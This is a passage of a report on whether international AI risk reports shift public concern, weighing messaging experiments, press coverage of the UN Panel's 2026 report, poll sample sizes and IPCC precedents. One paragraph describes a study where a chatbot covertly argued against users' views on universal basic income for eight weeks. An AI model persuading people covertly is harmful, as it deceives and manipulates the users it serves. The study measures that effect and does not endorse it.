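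Survey respondents can raise their ratings of every danger at once, but institutions have to divide limited time and money among dangers. A parliamentary committee that has time for ten hearings a year must drop a subject to add one, and a funder who spends $5 million on loss of control can't spend the same money on biased hiring software. The 2026 Safety Report made a small trade-off of this kind when it dropped bias and privacy to focus on emerging risks, though other bodies may have made up for the lost attention.

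The null result therefore doesn't refute the House of Lords committee's concern, which was about policymakers. Newsom's bills don't settle the question either, because nobody knows what he would have signed if fewer people had been talking about extinction. To test whether the argument holds for institutions, researchers would need to track hearings, budgets and staff time, and credibly estimate what each institution would otherwise have done.

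### Telling people that experts agree

A report might also persuade people by showing them that experts agree. Researchers studying climate change have a theory of how this works, the gateway belief model. It has five steps:

1. A person underestimates how many scientists agree about something. She might guess that 60% of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet.
2. She reads a consensus message saying that the true figure is 97%.
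3. Her estimate of scientific agreement rises. This estimate is the "gateway".
4. Because she gives some weight to scientists' judgement, she becomes more convinced that the problem is real and more worried about it.
5. Her stronger belief and worry make her more willing to support action.

The effect usually shrinks as it passes from a person's estimate of expert agreement to her own belief, and then to her support for a policy. Suppose a message raises her estimate by 20 percentage points, each of those points raises her belief by 0.01 on a seven-point scale, and each point of belief adds 0.3 to her policy support. Her support then rises by 20 × 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.06 points. These numbers are invented, but experiments on climate messages have found a similar pattern. In one experiment with 10,527 people across 27 countries, the standard message raised estimates of scientific agreement by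 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary). It raised belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and worry by about 0.05, and it did not directly increase support for public action.

*Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* largely answers the objection that participants who have just read "97%" may simply repeat it. In its reanalysis, the message corrected misperceptions even on the unlikely assumption that every answer at or near 97% came from memory or a wish to please the researchers. The later steps are harder to establish because researchers can randomise who reads the message, but not who comes to believe that scientists agree. People who trust science may be more willing both to accept the figure and to support action, without one causing the other.

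*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published in *Science Communication* in February 2026, applied the model to AI in two preregistered experiments. Consensus messages indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. People who saw the messages perceived more agreement among scientists, which gave them more favourable beliefs and more hope. Beliefs mattered more when people thought scientists were bad at working together, and hope mattered more when they thought scientists were good at it.

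Those messages were about using AI for the good of society, and they worked partly through hope, so a warning can't be expected to work the same way.

Anyone writing a warning would also struggle to find a figure like 97%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose their three biggest concerns, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. A better candidate is the survey finding that 78% of AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But even that could backfire if people already guess that 90% of experts are concerned, because an accurate message would lower their estimate and, according to the gateway belief model, might make them worry less.

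### Who gives the warning

The closest thing to a test of official warnings about AI is a Chinese experiment from April 2026. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes showing 635 adults a mock post on the social network Weibo for 40 seconds. Each post described a "visible" or "invisible" AI risk and came from one of six sources: governments, scientists, AI companies, traditional media, science influencers or an AI. Participants rated their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post. They also rated their fear of AI and the post's credibility.

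Zhang has released the data and the design but not the findings, so we don't yet know whether people took the warning more seriously when it came from a government. The experiment used 12 versions of the post, covering two types of risk and six sources, with about 53 people per version, or 106 per source. That is enough to detect a moderate difference between governments and scientists, but not one as small as the effect of climate messages on worry. Everyone saw a warning, so the experiment can compare sources with one another but not with no warning at all.

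In climate experiments announced by Boston College, scientists and ordinary citizens did more to mobilise people than governments and companies did, and the same may be true of AI warnings. The researchers want to find out whether scientists and citizens are persuasive everywhere or whether people respond to whoever they trust most. If it depends on trust, government backing could help an AI risk report in one country and hurt it in another.

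### Live audiences and a real incident

Two other studies tested longer and livelier warnings, but neither had a control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then led a conversation that included counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

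The change in the median exaggerates the effect. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the reported median could only jump from one range's midpoint to another's. The average rose by 6 percentage points, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

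The attendees were unusual in that they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have given higher answers afterwards because they felt it was expected. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and may have been less impressed by the talk. The study suggests that a talk can sway interested newcomers, at least immediately afterwards, but it is poor evidence about the public.

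Experts may be harder to persuade, though the evidence is limited here too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned AI experts to read either a warning by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. This design is better than the Harvard survey's, but with 111 experts, each of the four groups had only about 28 people, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

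The second study without a control group used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative and liberal Americans. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

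Engagious gives no participant numbers, and it changed more than one thing between rounds. In the August script, it also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes, or a different group of listeners, could explain part of the improvement. The aim was also to find a persuasive case for safety rules, not to measure how persuasive a typical warning is.

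Even so, the result suggests that the UN Panel's September brief, which dealt with the same incident, had a better chance of convincing sceptics than a synthesis about what might happen. Nobody has tested the brief, however. Engagious also found in July that participants supported six specific safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, a report doesn't need to frighten people to win support for safety policies.

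### From opinion to action

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

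Jobs scored highest, children also scored well, and existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They suggested that existential risk scored low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience, but the test didn't examine any of these explanations.

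The study also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. A forced choice produces a ranking even if all 18 messages are persuasive, or none are. The result is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline about extinction can make extinction seem more plausible and still be less likely than a message about jobs to make someone write to Congress. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so the result doesn't show that every warning about catastrophe is weak. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence can affect a theme's score, and one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health. The team came from two advocacy and policy organisations, the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and a campaign agency, Blue State, so they have practical experience of the subject and an interest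 in the answer.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that did include a control group and a real petition. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and the economy, or no statement. The statements read like a politician's speech, but the researchers told participants they were fictitious. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

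The statements did not mobilise people to the same extent. The optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Across the whole experiment, almost 43% of people said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did so on Change.org. Although the statements were about jobs, not catastrophe, this gap is a good reason to distrust any study that only asks people what they would do.

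### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown people an actual international report on AI or varied whether governments had backed it. The table shows how far existing studies are from doing so.

| Study | What people saw or heard | Compared with | Source of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Rewritten news headlines | No headlines, or other headlines | Not varied |
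| Hou and colleagues | Excerpts from published articles | Neutral articles about AI | Not varied |
| Zhang | A mock Weibo post | The same kind of post from other sources | Six sources, including governments and scientists |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | The same people beforehand | Not varied |
| Engagious | A campaign script | An earlier version of the script | Company leaders, then a real incident |
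| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short campaign messages | One another | Not varied |
| Battiston and colleagues | A fictitious political statement | No statement | Not varied |

Zhang's experiment comes closest, but a government giving a warning is different from governments backing a report that independent scientists wrote.

A better experiment could use a passage of about 600 words from the 2026 Safety Report, on loss of control for example. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four groups:

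- People who read a neutral text about AI of the same length.
- People who read the passage with no author.
- People who read it with a true statement that over 100 independent experts contributed.
- People who read it with that statement and a further one, also true, that the British government commissioned the report and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

Comparing the neutral text with the anonymous passage would show the effect of the content. Adding the experts would show the effect of their authority, and adding the governments the effect of official backing. The wording must not say that governments endorse the findings.

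Before any question mentions AI, the researchers should ask people to name the most important problems facing their country. This would measure salience only roughly, because everyone would just have read about AI. The researchers could then ask how worried people are, and have them divide 100 hours of parliamentary time among catastrophe, present harms from AI and other subjects. Dividing the hours would test the distraction argument under the scarcity that institutions face. A separate survey a month later, with no visible connection to the first, would measure salience more cleanly and show whether any effect had lasted. The researchers should also record trust in government beforehand. If official backing persuades some people and puts off others, the average effect could be close to zero even though many people reacted.

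The experiment would have to be large. As a rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups requires about 16/*d*² people in each. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 across four groups. Detecting a difference of 0.05, about the size of the climate message's effect on worry, would take about 6,400 per group, or 25,600 across four groups.

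Most people never open a report, and even a perfect survey would not capture this. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much such a lack of exposure can matter. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For some, the chatbot was instructed to argue covertly against their view of universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without suspicion. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, because the subject rarely came up. When people did hear the arguments, in a single openly persuasive conversation, opinion shifted by the equivalent of 21 points.

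If reading a report raised a rating by 0.28 points, as in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, and 2% of adults read it, the national average would rise by less than 0.006 points, which is too little for an ordinary poll to detect. News coverage could reach many more people, but it would shorten the report and might distort it.

Researchers could therefore run a second experiment around a real release. The UN Panel's next annual report is meant to inform a meeting in May 2027, so they would have time to prepare. On the day of publication, they could email the summary to a random half of a large survey panel and later question both halves. Suppose 30% of the emailed half read the summary, nobody in the other half did, and average worry rose by 0.03 standard deviations more in the emailed half. The effect on readers would be 0.03 divided by 0.30, or 0.10 standard deviations, provided the email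 had no effect on people who didn't read the summary. The experiment would not measure any effect of news coverage that reached both halves equally. To learn about policymakers, the researchers could offer briefings on the report to a random selection of legislators' offices and compare the questions those legislators later asked with those asked by the rest.

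## News coverage and opinion polls around release dates

Nobody has yet run such an experiment around a real release, so the evidence comes from news stories, web searches and opinion polls. Four releases matter most: the first full Safety Report (29 January 2025), the second (3 February 2026), the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* (1 July 2026) and its brief on AI agents (21 September 2026). News organisations in several countries covered the UN Panel, and Americans became more worried about AI between early 2025 and early 2026. The polls can't show whether the reports contributed to this rise, because the samples were too small to detect a modest effect and much else happened in the same months.

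### How much attention the releases got

No published study appears to have counted the news stories about any of the four releases. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) says large-scale research on public discussion of AI is still fairly limited. In one of the earlier studies it reviews, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI. Their data end years before the first Safety Report, so journalists were already writing more about the subject before any of the reports came out.

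A few articles found online can't replace a count of news coverage, because they don't show how many newspapers ignored a release or put it on an inside page. A careless count would also include press releases, such as PR Newswire's announcement of the second Safety Report, which appears on the website of the Australian news agency AAP.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which sorted AI news from six regions by type of risk, is the closest thing to a baseline. In Europe, 52.2% of the articles covered societal risks, 34.3% legal and rights-related risks, and 9.0% existential risks. The share covering existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East. The study came out in the same month as the first full Safety Report, so repeating it could show whether the mix of subjects has changed since then, but not why.

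Web searches are a more direct measure of public curiosity, but they are easy to misread. *Google Trends Data*, a methodological note from the OECD's AI observatory, explains that Google provides an anonymised sample of searches, grouped by topic. Researchers usually work with figures that show relative interest, so a rise from 50 searches per million to 100 looks the same as a rise from 5,000 to 10,000.

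If a Safety Report had come out on 4 June 2025, many people would probably have credited it with a rise in searches that began the next day. According to *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June, stayed high until 1 August and returned to their earlier trend the next day. Neither the Safety Report team nor the UN Panel published anything during that period. One suggested cause was a European Commission consultation on high-risk AI, but it opened on 6 June, a day after the jump. *Why Is Anxiety About AI Tools Outpacing Enthusiasm?*, published by PCMA, a trade association for event organisers, describes a commercial study that found a 256% rise in searches about AI regulation and privacy between late May and late June. Its researchers attributed the rise to possible regulation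 by the US government. Nobody has tested either explanation. The abrupt start and finish could also mean that something changed in Google's data rather than in the public's mood.

Better data exist for the first full edition. Urman, Hannák and Baumann archived Google's lists of suddenly popular searches in 125 countries from 28 November 2024 to 3 January 2026. Google keeps these lists for only seven days. Researchers could use the archive to check for a surge in searches around the edition's release on 29 January 2025, or around the two Key Updates that autumn, but it ends a month before the second edition. The lists contain only searches that rise sharply, so finding no surge would not rule out a modest increase.

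Even heavy coverage may not change what the public cares about. Trippenbach and colleagues thought the Center for AI Safety's short statement on extinction risk had attracted more public and media attention than any other warning so far, but they found little strong evidence that such warnings had made people more interested in regulating AI.

### From the Panel's text to the headlines

Readers can trace where one warning in the UN Panel's July report lost its qualifications between the body of the text and the headlines.

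The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ended its report's section on AI agents by calling for oversight to ensure that society does not deploy systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm", but it didn't say how large that potential was. In the executive summary, the Panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A few sentences later, it added that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents won't violate instructions. That is a separate claim, because an agent can violate an instruction, such as one to use British spelling, without causing a catastrophe.

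Bengio combined the two claims in the press release, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, either on its own or because of malicious users (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). This sounds more alarming than the summary, but it is a fairly weak claim because it does not predict harm. He also kept two qualifications, the word "currently" and the condition that capabilities continue to increase. Ressa was blunter in the same press release, saying that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high.

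According to a United Nations transcript, Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" at the launch. She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre rather than towards the most alarming claim. Bengio repeated the summary's wording, including "may".

The news agency Reuters then wrote a story that many outlets could republish. In the version used for The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, the first sentence says the whole Panel warned that there are no guarantees AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Bengio had said this in his own name, and had said there are "currently" no guarantees. Reuters includes both details when it quotes him in the third and fourth paragraphs, so someone who read that far would get an accurate account.

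The title would have misled anyone who read no further, because neither the Panel nor Bengio had warned of catastrophic harm *to science*. Someone most likely garbled the phrase "science currently cannot guarantee", turning a statement about the limits of science into a warning of harm to it. The headline at the top of the article, "UN panel warns AI is outpacing scientific understanding, government policy", is accurate. But the garbled version is still in the page's title, which browsers and search engines commonly display, and in the title that the page supplies to Facebook. The page supplies the accurate headline to X, so the same article can appear with different warnings on the two sites.

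Other editors handled the story better:

- The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), from Pakistan, also used a Reuters story. Its headline kept the "may". "Unchecked" came from a different sentence in the summary, about deploying AI too quickly.
- The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, ran a Reuters list of the main findings. It began with AI's benefits as well as its risks and correctly attributed the line about guarantees to Bengio.
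- Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) had a neutral headline and kept Bengio's qualifications. It shortened Ressa's quotation, however, and the words it cut included "our species".
- Moon (2026), in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, covered the same release for the technology site Engadget under a headline with no catastrophe in it.

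The UN's own news service was less careful than some of these outlets. Its 5 July story, which appeared in Global Issues as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), put the most frightening phrase in the headline, leaving out the word "may" and not attributing the phrase to anyone.

News coverage distorted a less dramatic finding more. The Panel's figure of a doubling every four to seven months applied to the length of "certain software tasks". Reuters reported that AI's "task complexity" was doubling at that rate, and The Express Tribune put this claim directly under its headline. Both omitted the limitation to software and replaced length with complexity, so a reader might conclude that AI was becoming twice as good at everything two or three times a year.

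In September, the headlines differed even more. In the headline announcing its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that key risk factors for loss of control had come together. Further down, it said that the brief "does not predict severe loss of control". A day later, Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP, ran in India under a headline about the Panel warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. Both headlines are compatible with the brief, which describes a serious problem but does not forecast a disaster. But people who saw only the first headline would have come away with nearly the opposite impression from people who saw only the second.

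This variation makes the effect of a release harder to measure. Most people who hear of a report see a headline, and because headlines differ, pollsters cannot look for the effect of a single message. Counting outlets also overstates how many newsrooms judged the report important, since The Jerusalem Post, The Express Tribune and The Standard all took their coverage from Reuters.

### Few people name AI as a top problem

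Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series is the best regular measure of salience. Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. It has no separate category for AI, and the closest is "advancement of computers/technology".

The July 2026 interviews began on the day the UN Panel released its report. After weighting its sample to match the population, Gallup (2026) recorded an answer in the technology category from about three of 1,200 people. By comparison, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. The technology category was also below 0.5% in February, when Gallup was interviewing people as the second Safety Report came out.

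The share rounded to 1% in April, fell below 0.5% from May to July, and was 1% again in August and September. These changes could be trivial. A rise from 0.4% to 0.6% would appear in the table as a rise from below 0.5% to 1%, but in a sample of 1,200 it amounts to two or three people. There was also no report to explain April's figure. By August, the public knew about both the Panel's report and the attack on Hugging Face, so even a real increase would have had at least two possible causes.

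The category probably misses some people who are thinking about AI. For example, someone who fears that a chatbot will replace them might answer "jobs", which Gallup counts under unemployment. Still, if the reports had made AI one of Americans' main concerns, more than three people in 1,200 would probably have mentioned it.

The picture may be similar elsewhere. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), based on interviews in 107 countries and areas, found that people's main priorities were the economy, work, governance and safety. Gallup announced the results on 4 February 2026, the day after the second Safety Report came out, but it must have done the interviews before then, so they can't show the report's effect.

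### Concern rose, but on an awkward schedule

Far more people say they are worried about AI when a pollster brings it up. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about it. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55%, a change too large to be due to chance. The share who expected more good fell by only 4 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 7, so much of the increase may have come from people who previously had no opinion.

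The second Safety Report came out between those two polls, and so did both Key Updates. So did 11 months of other news.

A longer series of polls makes it harder to attribute changes in public concern to the reports. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which describes surveys done with Bentley University, puts the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good at 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Concern therefore fell between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, when Bengio's team published its interim report, and rose between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, when it published its second full edition. Anyone who attributes the rise to the second edition would also have to explain why the interim report didn't prevent the fall. Gallup's article gives only the years of the surveys, so it can't be used to measure changes over days or weeks.

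Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey whose interviews began two weeks after the second Safety Report. In the survey, 42% of Americans expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade, while 17% expected a positive effect. Without an earlier survey for comparison, nobody can tell whether those figures had changed. Annenberg also asked about AI's impact in seven areas, which ranged from medical research to household utility costs and did not include catastrophic risk.

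Outside the United States, people have become both more nervous and more hopeful about AI. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that the share of people worldwide who said AI products made them nervous rose to 52% in 2025. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 55% to 59%. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points, before the country hosted the February 2026 summit and before the second Safety Report came out.

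Our World in Data, a research publication, notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. It relies on two YouGov surveys of Americans, which come out twice a year. One measures whether working adults worry that their jobs will be automated, and the other measures whether people think robots will ever become more intelligent than humans. Neither covers catastrophe, and both could miss an effect of a report's release that lasted only a month.

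AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides the most relevant baseline for the UN Panel's July report. Three weeks before the report's release, 56% of likely voters said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. The second question is directly about one of the Panel's main subjects, but it combines two claims, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. A later survey would also have had little room to find an increase from 84%.

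| Poll | What it asked | Sample | Interview dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, most important problem | The country's most important problem, in people's own words | 1,200 US adults in July, by telephone; margin of error ±4 points | Monthly, including 2–16 February and 1–19 July 2026 |
| Bentley-Gallup | Whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts | US adults | Yearly, 2023–2026 |
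| Quinnipiac | How concerned people are about AI; whether it will do more harm or good in daily life | 1,397 US adults, by telephone; ±3.3 | 19–23 March 2026, with some questions repeated from April 2025 |
| Annenberg | Whether AI's impact on the country over 10 years will be positive or negative | 1,330 US adult citizens, mostly online; ±3.5 | 17 February–20 March 2026 |
| AI Policy Institute | Whether people are more excited about AI's growth or concerned about its risks | 1,007 likely US voters from opt-in online panels; ±4.2 | 10–11 June 2026 |
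| Stanford AI Index | Whether AI products and services make people nervous | People in over 30 countries | 2024 and 2025 |
| YouGov | Whether people worry about the automation of their jobs | Working US adults | Twice a year |

Using one pollster's result as the "before" and another's as the "after" would not fill the gaps, because the wording and samples differ too much. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, younger adults were more negative, with 47% of those under 30 saying AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. Combining these surveys could make a difference between questions look like a change in opinion.

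### What else could have worried people

Worry about jobs is the most obvious alternative explanation. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, a bigger increase than in the share who expected harm in daily life. Among people with jobs, the share worried that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Bentley-Gallup found a smaller rise, from 73% to 79%, in the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over ten years.

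Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, are also unpopular. Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans would oppose one in their community. Of those, 72% mentioned electricity costs and 64% water use. Someone who expects a higher electricity bill may well tell a pollster that they are "very concerned" about AI without having thought about loss of control.

Parents have other reasons to worry, and these involve AI systems already in use. The UN Panel described lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to suicides by minors. It also described testimony to Congress from a mother whose 14-year-old son had died after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot.

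New products and incidents are a particular problem for studying the releases, because several happened close to release dates. The British law firm Wiggin noted that OpenAI's o3 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had appeared in the weeks before the first full Safety Report. The UK government presented that edition as preparation for the Paris summit, so the summit was also in the news around that time. On 1 July 2026, an Al Jazeera reporter told the Panel's co-chairs that the US government had withdrawn access to two AI models, Mythos and Fable 5, and restored it the night before. The attack on Hugging Face had been public for two months when the September brief came out.

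Most of these events would have moved concern in the same direction as a report. To separate their effects from the report's, a pollster could ask about several dangers before and after a release. If worry about loss of control rose within a few days while worry about jobs and electricity bills stayed the same, the report would be a more plausible cause. None of these polls asked such a set of questions both before and after a release.

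### How big an effect a poll could detect

Even if nothing else affected opinion, ordinary polls would probably be too imprecise to detect a report's effect. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question before a release and another 1,000 the same question afterwards, and about half say yes each time. Chance alone would typically make the two results differ by about 2.2 percentage points. This is the standard error of the difference, √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000).

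A real change has an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% threshold if it is about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly 6 points.

If 5% of adults hear of the report and 10% of those people change their answer, all in the same direction, the national shift is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. Detecting that shift would require 2 × 0.25 × 2.8² ÷ 0.005², or about 157,000, people in each of two polls, one before the release and one after. That is as many people as in 157 ordinary polls of 1,000 each.

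The 5% and 10% are assumptions, so it helps to see how the answer changes with them.

| Adults who hear of the report | Of those, share who change their answer | National shift | People needed in each poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| 20% | 10% | 2 points | 9,800 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 points | 1,600 |
| 5% | 100% | 5 points | 1,600 |

If only one adult in 20 hears of a report, two polls of 1,000 people each can't reliably detect its effect, even if it changes the mind of everyone who hears of it (last row).

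Real polls do somewhat worse than this, because weighting the answers to match the population makes them less precise. Two polls with Quinnipiac's published margin of error could reliably detect a change of about 7 points. With Gallup's July margin, the figure is about 8. Quinnipiac found rises of 11 and 14 points, which are well above this level, so American opinion did change. But the polls can't show whether the Safety Report contributed half a point to those rises.

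Some poll questions also leave little room for measured concern to rise. If 80% of the public is already very or somewhat concerned, only about a fifth of the people who hear of a report can join that group. If 5% of the public hears of it, the total can rise by at most 1 point. Pollsters would do better to track the "very concerned", who were 38% of Quinnipiac's sample.

Gallup's question about the country's most important problem is more sensitive, because hardly anyone names technology and rare answers vary less by chance. Comparing two simple random samples of 1,200 people could reliably detect a rise from 1% to about 2.5%. That rise would represent about 4 million of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, so a smaller but politically useful increase could easily go unnoticed.

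### Why a flat line doesn't prove there was no effect

If two polls of 1,000 people each gave the same result, the 95% confidence interval for the change in opinion would run from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 4 points. The polls would be good evidence against a large shift, but little evidence against a shift of 2 points and no evidence against one of half a point.

A flat trend in the polls also shows only the net change in concern. If a report raised concern by 2 points in the same month that a popular medical use of AI lowered it by 2, the polls would show no change, even though concern would have fallen without the report.

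National averages can also hide a large effect on a small group. A poll of 1,000 adults would probably not include any of the few hundred legislators and staff who can change a law.

When an event happens during a poll, researchers can compare people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. So far, this method hasn't helped. Gallup's February interviews began one day before the second Safety Report came out, so too few people were interviewed before the release. Its July interviews began on the release date, so nobody was interviewed beforehand.

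Interviewing the same people twice would require a smaller sample, because much of the random variation between polls comes from asking different people. If people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.8, the sample size needed to detect a half-point shift would fall from 157,000 to about 31,000, which is still far larger than that of a normal poll.

A cheaper first step would be to ask people whether they have heard of the Safety Report or the UN Panel. None of these pollsters reports having asked this. Some respondents claim to know of things they have never heard of, so the pollster should also ask about an invented report. If 7% claimed to know the real report and 5% claimed to know the invented one, true awareness might be only about 2%. A report that reaches 2% of adults can directly change the answers of at most 2%, so there would be little point in looking for its effect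 in a national poll of ordinary size.

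## What climate panel reports did to public attention

The first AI report in either series came out in May 2024, so researchers have few releases and polls to compare. Climate reports go back much further, to 1990, when the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, published its first assessment. In each cycle, the IPCC produces separate reports on the physical science, the impacts, and mitigation (ways to cut emissions), followed by a synthesis. It also publishes special reports in between.

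A major IPCC report usually gets a burst of coverage that fades within days or weeks. Public concern about climate change has risen and fallen mostly with other things, especially what politicians were saying and how the economy was doing.

### How much coverage the reports got

In *Climate uncertainties and their discontents*, Ekwurzel, Frumhoff and McCarthy (2011) counted American print and online articles about climate change in the 14 days after each of six assessments came out.

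| Assessment | Share of US climate articles that reported on it |
|---|---|
| US National Climate Assessment, 2000 | About 4% |
| Arctic Climate Impact Assessment, 2004 | About 17% |
| IPCC physical science report, February 2007 | About 19% (737 articles) |
| IPCC impacts report, April 2007 | About 10% |
| US government assessment, June 2009 | About 4% |
| National Research Council reports, 2010 | About 5% |

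The 2009 result suggests that clear writing and good timing are not enough to draw public attention to a report. Communications specialists helped write that assessment, and the government launched it at a White House press conference while Congress was debating a climate bill. Ekwurzel and colleagues thought the Arctic report did better partly because its authors kept promoting it long after the launch. This explanation is plausible, but six releases are too few to establish it, and two of the three researchers worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that does this kind of promotion.

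The bursts are also short. *Three graphs breaking down media coverage of the IPCC's big report* (Hope, 2013) found 53 stories about the 2013 physical science report in nine British newspapers. Coverage peaked at 19 stories the day after the release and had almost stopped by the following Friday.

The 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming got much more attention than journalists had expected. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (2018), a research group at the University of Colorado Boulder, found that worldwide coverage of climate change that October was 43% higher than in September and 51% higher than a year earlier. It credited both the report and a season of hurricanes and typhoons, so the report accounts for only part of the increase. The IPCC released the report at 9 p.m. on a Sunday, US Eastern time. By the next morning, only 22 of the top 50 American newspapers had mentioned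 it on their homepages, according to a count reprinted in TheClimate.Vote's *Daily Global Warming News Digest* (2018).

Later reports drew less engagement online than the 2018 report. Axios' *Internet response to dire UN climate report was muted vs. 2018* (2021) compared the likes, comments and shares that stories about three reports got in the first three days after each release. Stories about the 2018 report got 1.76 million, those about a 2019 report on land got 286,000, and those about the 2021 physical science report got 985,000. Axios suggested that the shock was fading, or that alarming headlines had put people off. Three releases on different subjects are too few to show which explanation is right, and social networks may also have changed which stories they promoted.

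In August 2021, when that physical science report came out, newspaper coverage worldwide rose only 6.5% from July, while radio coverage rose 53% (Media and Climate Change Observatory, 2021). Newspaper coverage was already very high, so it had less room to rise. Regional figures in the observatory's *MeCCO Monthly Summaries* (2021) range from a rise of 52% in Africa to falls of 10% on American television and 27% in Germany, where deadly floods had dominated the news in July.

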